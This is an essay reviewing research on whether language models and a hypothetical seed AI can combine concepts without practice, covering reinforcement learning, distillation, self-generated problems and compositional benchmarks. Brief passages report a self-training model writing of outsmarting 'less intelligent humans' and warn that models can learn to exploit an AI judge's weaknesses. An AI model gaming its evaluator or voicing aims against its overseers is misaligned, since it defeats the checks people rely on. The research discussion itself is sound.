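In the arithmetic experiment, the model could solve a problem by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. When its supervised examples showed both methods, reinforcement learning taught it which one suited each problem, and its accuracy on problems of six to nine steps rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. When the examples showed only the forward method, reinforcement learning never led the model to work backwards, and its accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 58.3%.

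Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied what kind of start is best. They invented thousands of biographies and taught a model two skills: recalling facts from its training and reading new facts in the prompt. A combined question needs both. For example, the model might read in the prompt that Amina Khan is the new chief editor of Global View, then be asked for the occupation of the editor's business partner. It has to remember who the partner is.

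The researchers tested the model on chains of relations it had practised, on new chains of familiar relations, and on chains that included a relation missing from all its training questions.

| Supervised training | Practised chains | New chains | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| About 181,000 combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

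Training on combined questions gave much better results on familiar relations but slightly worse ones on new relations. The researchers then gave several models reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned the skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy at all three levels. Models that had started with a small share of the combined questions hardly improved, although their accuracy had been similar before the reinforcement learning. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well either.

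Once a model had both skills, training on just fifty combined questions improved its accuracy significantly. With less than a tenth of the combined questions, it matched a model trained on all of them.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks for the middle version of the claim, that a learner that has the concepts needs no practice at combining them, because the separate skills already required combining facts. The questions for each skill linked two to five facts, and the model had trained on about 90,000 such questions. It had therefore practised following a chain of facts, and only had to learn from the 50 combined questions how to switch between its memory and the prompt. This fits the arithmetic experiment, where a model had to see some linked problems before it could learn from longer ones.

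### Practising the parts or the whole

There are far fewer atomic skills than combinations of them, so training on the atomic skills might be the more efficient use of a fixed amount of training. Kong and colleagues tested this with string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues, but also varied the routing, meaning which earlier results each function receives. They first gave a model supervised training on chains of three functions, then 300 rounds of reinforcement learning on either single parts or chains of three.

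On new chains of four, the model got 4.8% right before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after practising single parts, and 42.6% after practising chains. Reinforcement learning on chains also raised its accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points, although it had never seen a function by itself in training.

In another test, the researchers removed a third of the functions from the reinforcement learning, and the model became worse at chains that used them. Adding the missing functions back on their own did not help much with longer chains, but adding them back inside chains did. A model apparently has to practise combining a function with others to do it well, but it doesn't have to practise the exact combination. The best results on new chains came when the reinforcement learning used combinations absent from the supervised examples.

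*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the same imbalance on a different kind of task, in which models had to update data structures such as lists and trees. A single task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

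Models that practised single operations got better at those but improved little on compound tasks. Models that practised compound tasks got better at both. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results had to be combined. On these tasks, practising single operations was almost useless, and the accuracy of models trained that way soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer.

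The researchers also derive a reason for the imbalance. The chance of failing a compound task is at most the error rate on single operations multiplied by a coverage factor, which measures how much more often a situation comes up in compound tasks than in single-operation training. For a ten-step task, this factor is at least ten if the model can reach the last step. With a factor of ten, a 1% error rate limits the failure rate to 10%. If compound tasks often lead to situations that were five times rarer in training, the limit rises to 50%. Errors don't accumulate this way in the other direction, because the first step of a compound task is a single operation. If a mistake there always spoils the answer, a model that rarely fails compound tasks must also rarely fail that step.

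The comparison slightly favours compound practice. Both groups had the same number of training steps, but the models that practised compound tasks performed more operations in total because each compound problem contains several. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since practice with chains was still better when Liang and colleagues gave each version of their model about the same number of operations.

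He, Li and colleagues then tested how far compound practice carries over to new tasks. It still helped when they changed the shape of the trees or the rule for connecting points in a graph. It helped only modestly when a task needed a skill the model had not practised, such as handling points in several dimensions or turning a story about medical appointments into a tree.

Experiments with mathematics problems gave similar results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of problems on those skills, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed two of the skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining ordinary problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. After practice on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after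 ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion weights solved 78%, compared with 58%.

Some structures remain difficult even after this kind of practice. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the expressions that models built in Countdown. The models learned to build expressions with more numbers and new shapes, but they mastered balanced expressions first and stayed unreliable on some lopsided ones of the same depth.

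For these models, the middle version is too strong. A model can know the parts and still need practice at combining before it combines them reliably, but it can often get that practice from other combinations. Lake and Baroni's network also needed practice at combining words, and it got that practice from other combinations by training on 100,000 invented languages.

### Was the ability there all along?

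Yue and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning. They compared models before and after this training by giving each many attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every test when given enough attempts. On one set of mathematics and science problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

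This measure detects abilities that a model rarely shows. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning can raise the 1% to 50% without teaching the model a new method. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models assigned fairly high probabilities to the improved models' solutions, which suggests that the original models could have produced them. In one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

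Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. One original model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics set, and for 24 of them, at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning.

One reply is that Yue and colleagues chose problems that the original models were already too good at solving. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern for single functions and pairs, but the opposite for longer chains. On chains of five, their model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment. Reinforcement learning gave a model a lead that remained after 512 attempts if it had first learned the two skills separately, but the lead had almost vanished after 32 if it had first trained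 directly on combined questions. They conclude that reinforcement learning can create new combinations or merely amplify old ones, depending on what the model learned beforehand.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this reply with a small model that rewrites strings of symbols. Its designers knew everything in its pretraining data and could check every step it wrote. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

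The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A chain of five functions uses only functions the model already knows, so whether solving it counts as a new ability depends on whether combining known functions counts as an ability in itself. Chen and colleagues found that models solved more mathematics problems when the prompt divided each problem into smaller questions. They conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge but were bad at combining it without guidance.

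Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the objection about earlier practice still stands. If reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning the model already had, the model must have acquired it during pretraining, when it predicted trillions of words, many of them from people's written reasoning. The model would then have learned to reason earlier, but not in less time.

### Did the learning period move, or did the model skip it?

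Yuan and colleagues' experiment can be described as either moving the learning period or skipping it. The model made 800,000 attempts in one pass through the practice problems, which supports the first description. Spread over all 15,625 chains of three that the 25 functions can form, these attempts would come to about 51 per chain. But the model never practiced any chain in the test, which supports the second description.

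The more useful description depends on how widely practice in one field helps in others. If it prepared a model for every other field, the amount of practice per combination, averaged over all the combinations the model met, would approach zero as their number grew, and it would be fair to say that the model "skipped" practice for each new one. If it helped only in its own field, the model would have to practice again in each new field.

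The evidence so far lies between these extremes. Practice with strings doubled a model's accuracy in Countdown, but only because the model already had Countdown's basic skills, and practice with data structures helped little on tasks that required new skills. All of these models were also pretrained, so none of them shows that a system can learn to reason without practice. The practice is therefore better described as moved and partly shared than as skipped, though being able to share it is still valuable.

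### What a seed AI would inherit

A seed AI developed from a present-day language model would start with the results of all this practice in its weights. It could interpret "triangular light bulb" without repeating the practice, perhaps with only a little thought. But it would also inherit the gaps in that practice, because its reinforcement learning would have favoured problems with checkable answers, and there is no answer key for what people mean by an unfamiliar phrase.

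The AI could also lose its inherited ability to reason whenever it redesigned itself. If it built a successor with a new architecture and random weights, the successor would not have that ability. The AI could put the successor through the same training again, or let it learn from the AI's worked solutions. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The successor would then have a shorter learning period because its predecessor had already been through a long one.

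If practice at reasoning carried over to every field, it would give the AI a general procedure for combining whatever concepts it had. The AI would then need only enough experience with each new concept to put it into a form the procedure could use.

A seed AI written from scratch, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2002, would inherit neither. It could not use reasoning to avoid having to learn to reason, because it would not yet have that ability. Its programmers could write the reasoning procedure themselves, as Lenat did for AM, but they would draw on their own years of practice.

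## Can a system turn its own reasoning into a fast skill?

If a seed AI worked out by reasoning that a "triangular light bulb" is a glass pyramid with rounded edges, its answer would be good, but it would take much longer than a person to reach it. To match human speed, the AI would have to turn its reasoning into a habit, learning from its own thoughts rather than from new experience of lamps or of how people talk about them.

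### How thinking can teach anything

People learn by explaining things to themselves, simulating events, comparing cases and reasoning, even though thinking brings in no information from outside. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo presents this as a paradox in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024). Someone may know that today is Wednesday and that they shouldn't use a certain car park on Wednesdays, yet drive into it because they never put the two facts together.

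Her solution is that the same information is more useful in some forms than in others. Most people can see at a glance that 48 is even, but need longer with XLVIII. Converting XLVIII to 48 adds no information but lets them use a quick test that didn't work before. Similarly, an AI could know that sharp glass cuts, that people screw in bulbs by hand and that pyramids have sharp edges, without having concluded that a pyramid-shaped bulb needs rounded ones. Once the AI has stored that conclusion, it can use it immediately.

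An AI with unlimited time and memory could draw every conclusion as soon as it learned the facts. Any set of facts has endless consequences, so real systems have to put off drawing a conclusion until they need it.

The conclusions may also be false. Valid deduction from true premises gives true conclusions, but explanation and simulation depend on assumptions that the thinker may not notice. Lombrozo expects them to be fairly reliable where evolution, experience or a designer has fitted them to the world. Learning by thinking can happen without new experience, but it still depends on what earlier experience or a designer supplied.

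People seem to store some of their conclusions and build on them later. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) told participants that an enemy was trying to bribe the officers of an army. The general had a 50% chance of defecting. Every other officer had a 70% chance if their superior defected and a 30% chance if the superior stayed loyal. Participants then used some officers' behaviour to judge whether another had defected.

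Suppose two officers under the same colonel both defect. The chance that the colonel defected is then 0.84. One can find the chance that the general defected by starting again from the two officers or by reusing the colonel's figure, which gives 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.64.

Half of the 146 participants got a simple question like the one about the colonel before a harder question that contained it, and the other half got it afterwards. People's answers to the simple question helped predict their answers to the harder one only when the simple question came first, with a correlation of 0.28. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster after the simple question than after a similar one that gave them nothing to reuse.

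The correlation is weak, but it suggests that people reuse their mistakes as well as their correct answers, since the right answer was the same for everyone. An AI that had once worked out that a triangular solid is usually a pyramid could reuse this for "triangular balloon", but it could also reuse a wrong answer, such as a flat triangle.

### When a habit pays for itself

*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes algorithms that do extra computation in advance so that they can answer many later questions quickly. Whether this saves computation overall depends on how many questions follow. Suppose reasoning takes *d* units of computation per use, the fast skill takes *h*, and training the skill takes *T*. Each use of the skill then saves *d* − *h*, so the savings equal the computation spent on training after *T* / (*d* − *h*) uses.

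Suppose an AI takes 10 seconds to reason out a phrase and 0.5 seconds to answer by habit. To train the habit, it spends 10,000 seconds reasoning out 1,000 phrases and another 9,000 seconds adjusting its weights. The habit then saves 9.5 seconds per phrase, so the AI recovers the 19,000 seconds after 2,000 more phrases. If it had to reason out the first 1,000 phrases anyway, training added only 9,000 seconds, which it recovers after about 950 phrases.

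Mistakes reduce the time the habit saves. If the habit gets 5 more phrases wrong per 100 than reasoning does, and each mistake takes a minute to correct, this adds an average of 3 seconds per phrase. The break-even point rises from 2,000 phrases to about 2,900.

Storing the answer to a single odd phrase is rarely useful, because the AI may never meet "triangular light bulb" again. A fast skill has to work on phrases the AI has not yet reasoned about.

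### Stored rules that slow a system down

Explanation-based learning, a method from the 1980s, can get a general rule from a single example. The article *Explanation-based learning* describes systems that explain why one example belongs to a concept, then turn the explanation into a rule for recognising other examples of the concept. Many other learning programs look for what a large number of examples have in common.

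Suppose a program is given a triangular light bulb with rounded edges. Its stored knowledge includes the facts that sharp glass cuts, that people handle bulbs and that manufacturers don't want to injure their customers, so it can explain why the edges are rounded. The explanation doesn't depend on the bulb giving light or having three sides, so the program leaves these details out of its rule. The resulting rule, to round the edges of any glass object that people handle, also works for a square vase. The program needed only one example but a lot of knowledge, and a mistake in that knowledge would have produced a bad rule.

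Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, learns in a similar way, called chunking. When its rules don't settle what to do next, Soar treats that question as a separate problem. Once it finds an answer, it traces which facts the answer depended on and stores a new rule that leads straight from those facts to the answer. The next time those facts hold, it can act without deliberating. A seed AI would have to do something very close to this.

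But storing more rules can make a program slower, which researchers call the utility problem. The problem solver PRODIGY used explanation-based learning to acquire rules about what to try next. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, points out that such rules are useful only if they save more time in total than the program spends checking whether they apply.

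Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, but it applies to only one decision in 100, and checking it takes one millisecond every time. On average, the rule saves half a millisecond per decision, which is less than the check takes. A thousand such rules would add half a second to every decision. In the break-even rule, *h* is now larger than *d*, so the system never recovers the time it spent on training.

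PRODIGY dealt with this by estimating how much time each rule took to use and how much it saved. In *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986) also had PRODIGY simplify its rules, since rules taken directly from explanations could be slow to use.

Even with these measures, the method failed to speed up some kinds of problem solving. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* attributes the method's successes to nonrecursive explanations, which don't contain smaller versions of themselves. The paper's theory also predicts that the program STATIC could sometimes match PRODIGY by analysing the definition of a problem, without solving any practice problems. A seed AI that analysed its own code would be trying to avoid practice in the same way.

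A standard neural network avoids Minton's version of the utility problem because it does the same amount of computation for each word, however many skills its weights hold. But learning a new skill can damage old ones, and a fast skill can still produce wrong answers.

### A slow player that trains a fast one

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by training a neural network to imitate the results of its own search. Given a position, the network immediately produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.

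AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself, using search to choose each move. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's move probabilities without searching, and to predict the winner. The improved network guides the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. This loop is called expert iteration.

Much of the skill becomes fast, but not all of it. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, at about 5,200 points with search and 3,050 without. The network alone was about as strong as the program that beat the European Go champion in 2015, but would have had almost no chance against the same network with search.

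AlphaZero learned without human games by playing millions of games against itself, and the rules determined who won each one. Its deliberation made this trial and error more efficient but did not replace it.

Language models can also learn from their own reasoning. In an early example called STaR, a model wrote out its reasoning on many problems and then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. This improves the reasoning but doesn't make it shorter.

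### Training a model to leave out the steps

Developers can also make the skill fast through distillation, which trains a model to answer directly where it first had to reason. In 2024, researchers tried this with Llama-2-70B-chat, a language model that is now well out of date. They gave it questions without answers and had it work through each one several times with intermediate steps. For questions with a single right answer, they kept the most common result. When the task was to judge between two answers, they kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers switched places. They then deleted the steps and trained the model on only the questions and final answers.

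| Task | Direct answers before training | Answers with intermediate steps | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through described flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Judging answers to writing tasks | 49.0% | 63.1% | 70.8% |
| Judging answers to maths problems | 60.0% | 61.7% | 77.0% |

The judging figures measure how often the model agreed with human experts. The model also learned to ignore misleading opinions in a question without first rewriting the question to remove them.

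The fast version sometimes did better than the reasoning it learned from, partly because of the filtering. If four of eight attempts are right and the other four give different wrong answers, the most common answer is the right one. Without the filter, accuracy on the last-letter task reached only 87.5%. Training the model on filtered answers it had given without reasoning also raised its accuracy, to 69.5%, so the gain didn't come from reasoning alone.

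Distillation failed on school maths problems. The researchers trained the model on 7,461 of its own answers, about 57% of which were right, but it remained poor at solving new problems directly. It could learn to judge maths answers quickly, but it couldn't learn to produce them quickly. A solution has several steps that depend on each other, and the model apparently couldn't do them all before writing its first word. The wrong answers in its training data probably also contributed to the failure.

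*Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when training examples leave out only some of the steps. The models had to carry out long series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the number is 5 and the next two operations are add 7 and multiply by 3. Written in full, the steps are 5 + 7 = 12 and 12 × 3 = 13, because 36 leaves a remainder of 13. A shorter format writes (5 + 7) × 3 = 13, which shows both operations but not the 12. An even shorter format also leaves out the first operation.

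The models needed more training to reach the same accuracy when each written step covered more operations. In a small test with ordinary maths problems, shortened solutions also required more examples than full ones. Seeing 6,000 examples 64 times instead of once helped models whose short format wrote out both operations, but harmed those whose short format skipped one, probably because they memorised the examples.

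Compression also made the skill less flexible. Some models had learned to handle operations only in pairs. They could solve problems with an even number of operations, including problems longer than any in training. With an odd number, one operation was left over, and they did little better than guessing.

Reinforcement learning fixed this, though the only feedback was whether the models' final answers were right. Their solutions first became much longer, then shorter again. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models split the pairs into single operations, then went back to using pairs for every operation except the one left over.

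A system that compressed its reasoning about "stone lion" into one step might similarly have trouble using the separate parts elsewhere. These models recovered the parts by trial and error. A seed AI that kept a record of its original reasoning might be able to look them up instead, but the experiment didn't test this. The models had also learned from the researchers' examples, not from their own reasoning.

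### Problems that a model sets itself

A system that learns from its own reasoning also needs problems to reason about. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models invent their own problems. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The model writes a short Python program and an input for it. Python runs the program to find the correct output, and rejects programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. The model then has to fill in one missing part of a problem by predicting the output, finding a suitable input, or writing the program from examples of what it does, and Python checks the answer.

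A correct answer earns 1 point. A proposed problem earns 1 minus the model's success rate on it, or nothing if the model always succeeds or always fails. For example, a problem the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This rewards the model for inventing problems it can only just solve.

A version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. The larger gain was in mathematics, even though the model had practised only with code. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people.

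However, the "zero" in the title refers only to training after pretraining. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, while Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker, gained only 3.2. The method seems to work best on models that have already learned a lot in pretraining.

Turning reasoning into a fast skill also takes a lot of practice. The two larger coding models were still improving after 200 rounds of training, and by then each had answered 38,400 problems, not counting the extra attempts used to measure difficulty.

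The models also used trial and error in their written reasoning. In one case, a model had to find a list of numbers and a target that would make a program return 1. It tried the list [1, 2], worked through the program step by step and saw that it failed. Without any outside correction, it tried three more examples before finding that [2, −1, 1] worked. During training, the models' answers became longer, especially for problems of this kind. The method therefore improved their reasoning without making it faster, and they would still need distillation to turn the result into a quick skill.

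### A model that adds concepts to itself

All these methods train a model on answers or on reasoning. In *Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chaudhry (2026) tries to change a model's concepts directly, which is closer to Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI could improve its own concepts by deliberation. The system adds a library of "concepts" to Mistral-7B, a small language model, without changing its weights. Each concept is a set of 16 directions in the space of the model's internal patterns.

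When the model is very uncertain about the next word, a small additional network proposes several new concepts that differ by random amounts. The system keeps the best one if it reduces error enough to justify the added complexity. It also merges concepts that work well together and deletes those it rarely uses. After 10,000 training steps, its library held 47 concepts.

Accuracy reportedly rose from 12.4% to 28.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and from 28.6% to 47.4% on competition mathematics. But the 12.4% starting score is hard to believe. François Chollet and colleagues, who created the puzzle test, reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, scored only 3%.

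The evidence has other weaknesses. The paper's scores for Llama-3-8B and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights are projections from the work on Mistral, not measurements. The paper gives no margins of error, and five of its references have what look like placeholder identification numbers. The training described uses at most about 5 million tokens, which is very little for such large improvements.

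The formula also casts doubt on the claim that the system creates new concepts. The formula finds the part of an internal pattern that already lies along a concept's directions and adds more of that part. If the pattern is (3, 1) and the concept points along the second number, the result at full strength is (3, 2). If the pattern is (3, 0), it stays the same. The method could strengthen a faint signal, but it can't add information that the pattern lacks.

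Until other researchers reproduce the results, they are very weak evidence that a model can improve its own concepts. Even if the results are right, they don't show that a model can do this by deliberation. The system tries random variations and keeps those that score well, so it too relies on trial and error rather than reasoning about what a concept should contain.

### When nothing can check the answer

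A system with a checker, such as Python or the rules of chess, can make and correct its mistakes without a teacher or any risk to the outside world, but no such checker exists for unfamiliar phrases.

One substitute is to have the system interpret the same phrase several times and keep the most common answer. This works if its mistakes vary, but not if it keeps making the same one. Suppose it misunderstands 30 of 100 phrases, each in the same way every time. The most common answers for those 30 will be wrong, and training on them will teach the system to give them faster, and perhaps with more confidence.

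A second model could judge the answers, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses. Reviewing one's own reasoning helps somewhat. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which people evaluated arguments without knowing that some were their own. They rejected about two-thirds of their own invalid arguments.

Even a checker that judges every output correctly can miss problems in the reasoning behind it. Python could check whether a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero had the right output, but not whether its reasoning was acceptable. In one case the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart" groups of intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

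A seed AI could ask people to check a small sample of its interpretations of unfamiliar phrases. If 30% of them were wrong, checking 20 chosen at random would reveal at least one mistake 99.9% of the time. A mistake would show that the AI's habit was unreliable, but the AI would still have to work out which of its other interpretations were wrong.

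## How well do current models handle new combinations?

The leading models of late 2026 usually make sense of combinations they have probably not seen before. On at least one test, they need about as few attempts as a person does. Most tests measure only whether the answers are correct. Many of the careful tests on language used open models that are now one to three years old, partly because the methods require a model's internal probabilities, which companies rarely release. Current models would probably score higher on these tests.

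### Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?

A counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, but most people agree that a counterfeit watch is still a watch. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) compared how language models and people judge 798 adjective-noun pairs of this kind, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The models had probably never seen 180 of the pairs, which did not occur in a large collection of web text. Almost all the models did as well on these pairs as on common ones.

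Llama 3 70B came closest to people. For 75% of the pairs, the probabilities it gave the five answers roughly matched the spread of people's answers. It did badly when an adjective had an unusual effect. For example, people disagreed about whether a homemade cat is a cat, but Llama's probabilities strongly favored yes.

The researchers also tried a kind of deliberation, in which Llama wrote 12 short stories about each pair and then answered the question separately for each story. Some of the homemade cats in its stories were knitted or made of cardboard, which brought its answers for that pair much closer to people's. Across all the pairs, though, this method matched people only 61% of the time. This is slight evidence against the weak version of the claim, in which reasoning reduces the practice needed. But Llama 3 had no special training in reasoning, and writing stories is an indirect way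 to think about a concept.

A model might also answer correctly without combining anything. It could infer that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf because scarves are accessories like purses, and a counterfeit purse is still a purse. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, wrote a program that worked this way, using people's answers for 279 common pairs. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with people, the program scored 0.25 on new pairs and Llama scored 0.17. The program's errors explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's errors. The researchers conclude that Llama probably combines the meanings of the words, though they accept that a program with more pairs to draw on might find better analogies.

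These results support a modest form of the middle version, in which a learner needs no practice with a particular pair. They don't show that it can combine concepts without any practice at combining, because the models had trained on a vast number of other pairs. Some of the "new" pairs may also have been in the models' training text, since the researchers could search only a public substitute for it.

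### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can have the information it needs to combine two words and still answer wrongly. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 12 models from four older families on three sets of questions. In one set, the models had to recognise that a red car is a red vehicle, but that a small elephant is not a small animal. They scored between 33 and 43 out of 100. Five of them scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get under this scoring method by giving the same answer to every question, if half the right answers are "yes".

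Neither larger size nor extra training in following instructions consistently improved models' performance. On another test set, which tests whether models can infer that someone who sets a new record has set a record, this training lowered one Llama 2 model's score from 78 to 18.

The researchers then recorded the models' internal patterns at every fifth layer. For two of the sets, including the one with the elephant, they trained a simple classifier to predict the right answers from these patterns, and it did better than chance for all the models. This resembles Shi's finding that a model can store a fact in a form it can't use for further reasoning. But the classifier learned from correct answers, so it had the kind of practice that is supposed to be unnecessary in the middle version. Dhar and her coauthors also point out that the models may not use this information when they answer.

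A lack of training data can't explain the failures, since "small elephant" is a standard example in linguistics and the models may well have read about it. The models might have failed for lack of deliberation, because they were not trained to reason at length before answering. For the middle version, the study is therefore a reason to be careful about what counts as "having" a concept, but it doesn't test what a reasoner can do with one.

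### Chocolate crocodiles

Noun compounds are harder because the reader has to infer how the nouns are related. In *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023), GPT-3 was given ten examples of the task and then generated explanations of 105 rare or new compounds. Judges accepted 84% of its explanations and 73% of those written by people. For established compounds, they accepted 96% of GPT-3's explanations. The human explanations came from online workers paid 12 cents per answer, so they had little reason to think for long.

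GPT-3 sometimes seemed to repeat memorised text, as when it explained "chocolate crocodile" as a large freshwater reptile native to Africa. Coil and Shwartz therefore searched a web collection for short runs of words from its answers. Correct explanations overlapped with the web more than incorrect ones did for established compounds, but less for new compounds. This suggests that GPT-3 had to go beyond familiar wording to explain new compounds correctly.

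Newer models can combine things that have almost nothing in common. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave random pairs of things to 35 models and 75 people. The paper's revised version includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The hardest task, the blend, was to find an abstract pattern that fits both things and use it to invent a new concept. Given Adam Smith and bacteria, one model proposed a "market colony", based on the pattern of independent agents whose local signals create order without central control.

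On average, the models found a valid pattern 43.4% of the time, compared with 12.8% for people. The best model on this task, GPT-5.6 Sol, found one 64.8% of the time. Once a model had a valid pattern, it described a coherent concept 97.1% of the time, so the difficulty was in finding what the two things had in common. For example, given photosynthesis and bread, Fable 5.1 suggested a porous material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of photosynthesis.

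The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks. Other language models judged the answers, and even when all three judges on a panel agreed, people agreed with them only 75% of the time. Questions that people skipped also counted as failures. Still, few of these random pairs probably had ready-made answers in the training data. The models had the concepts and needed no practice with the pair, as the modest form of the middle version predicts.

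### Writing down the rule

*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem of test combinations leaking into the training data by showing the model every combination and having it write the rule as a program. A seed AI that designed its own combining procedure would have to do something similar.

In the task, each input is a row of four letters, each with two possible values, so there are 16 inputs. The output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars in which each letter controls four cells. The model sees all 16 inputs and their grids. A program that simply lists them would show no understanding of how the letters combine. It would need four letters and 16 cells for each input, or 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 entries, and would score 0. The best program needs only one short rule for each of the eight letter values, or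 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 entries, and scores 100. Each wrong grid adds 20 entries, which can lower the score by about seven points.

A careful reasoner would need only five of the examples. It could compare one row of letters with the four rows that each differ from it by a single letter. In each comparison, the cells that change are the ones the differing letter controls.

| Model | Each letter controls a row | A square block | A column | Four random cells |
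|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reasoning models did well when the rule had a familiar shape and almost completely failed when it didn't. The five-example method works equally well for all four layouts, so the models evidently weren't using it. They didn't fail because they couldn't write the program, since the four models Xu and colleagues checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when the random rule was described in words.

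A model can also combine concepts correctly without being able to describe how. After eight examples with the row layout, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted every unseen grid correctly, but the programs it wrote scored only 64.5. This would matter for a seed AI, which would need to describe its combining procedure before it could improve it.

The researchers generated these rules at random, so the training data can't have contained them. Given the same 16 examples, reasoning models generally did better than non-reasoning models, which fits the weak version. But most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

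### Drawing several things at once

Image models face the task most like the original exercise with the triangular light bulb, because they have to produce the picture. A common test, GenEval2, has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of parts from three to ten (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026). *EPIC* (2026) reports that one small model, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, met 79% of the individual requirements in such prompts but met every requirement in only 34% of the prompts.

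Ordinary mistakes are enough to explain this result, even though it looks like a failure to combine. If each requirement had an independent 79% chance of success, the model would get about 49% of three-part prompts and 10% of ten-part prompts right. Its average over all eight levels would be about 25%, which is lower than its real score. However, the 79% was measured on crowded pictures, so it already includes any errors caused by the parts interfering with each other.

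The *EPIC* method checks each requirement separately, then edits the picture or draws a new one if something is wrong. This raised the share of completely correct pictures to 71%. The method works by trial and error, but within a single prompt and without new training.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* that image models did worse on concepts that rarely appear together than on common combinations. The models also did worse when a prompt changed a law of nature, even if the prompt described the result. Replacing common nouns with descriptions of the same things helped noticeably. A model may associate "light bulb" so strongly with a round shape that adding "triangular" has little effect, while adding it to "a glass shell around a glowing wire" would have more.

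Reasoning before drawing can help a lot. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested image models on 801 deliberately difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture passed only if it met every hard requirement. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts for the image model GPT-Image-2.5. For the dice, a rewritten prompt could specify 16 sixes and seven fives, so the image model would have no arithmetic to do.

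| System | All prompts | Prompts that need a calculation | Spatial and 3D prompts |
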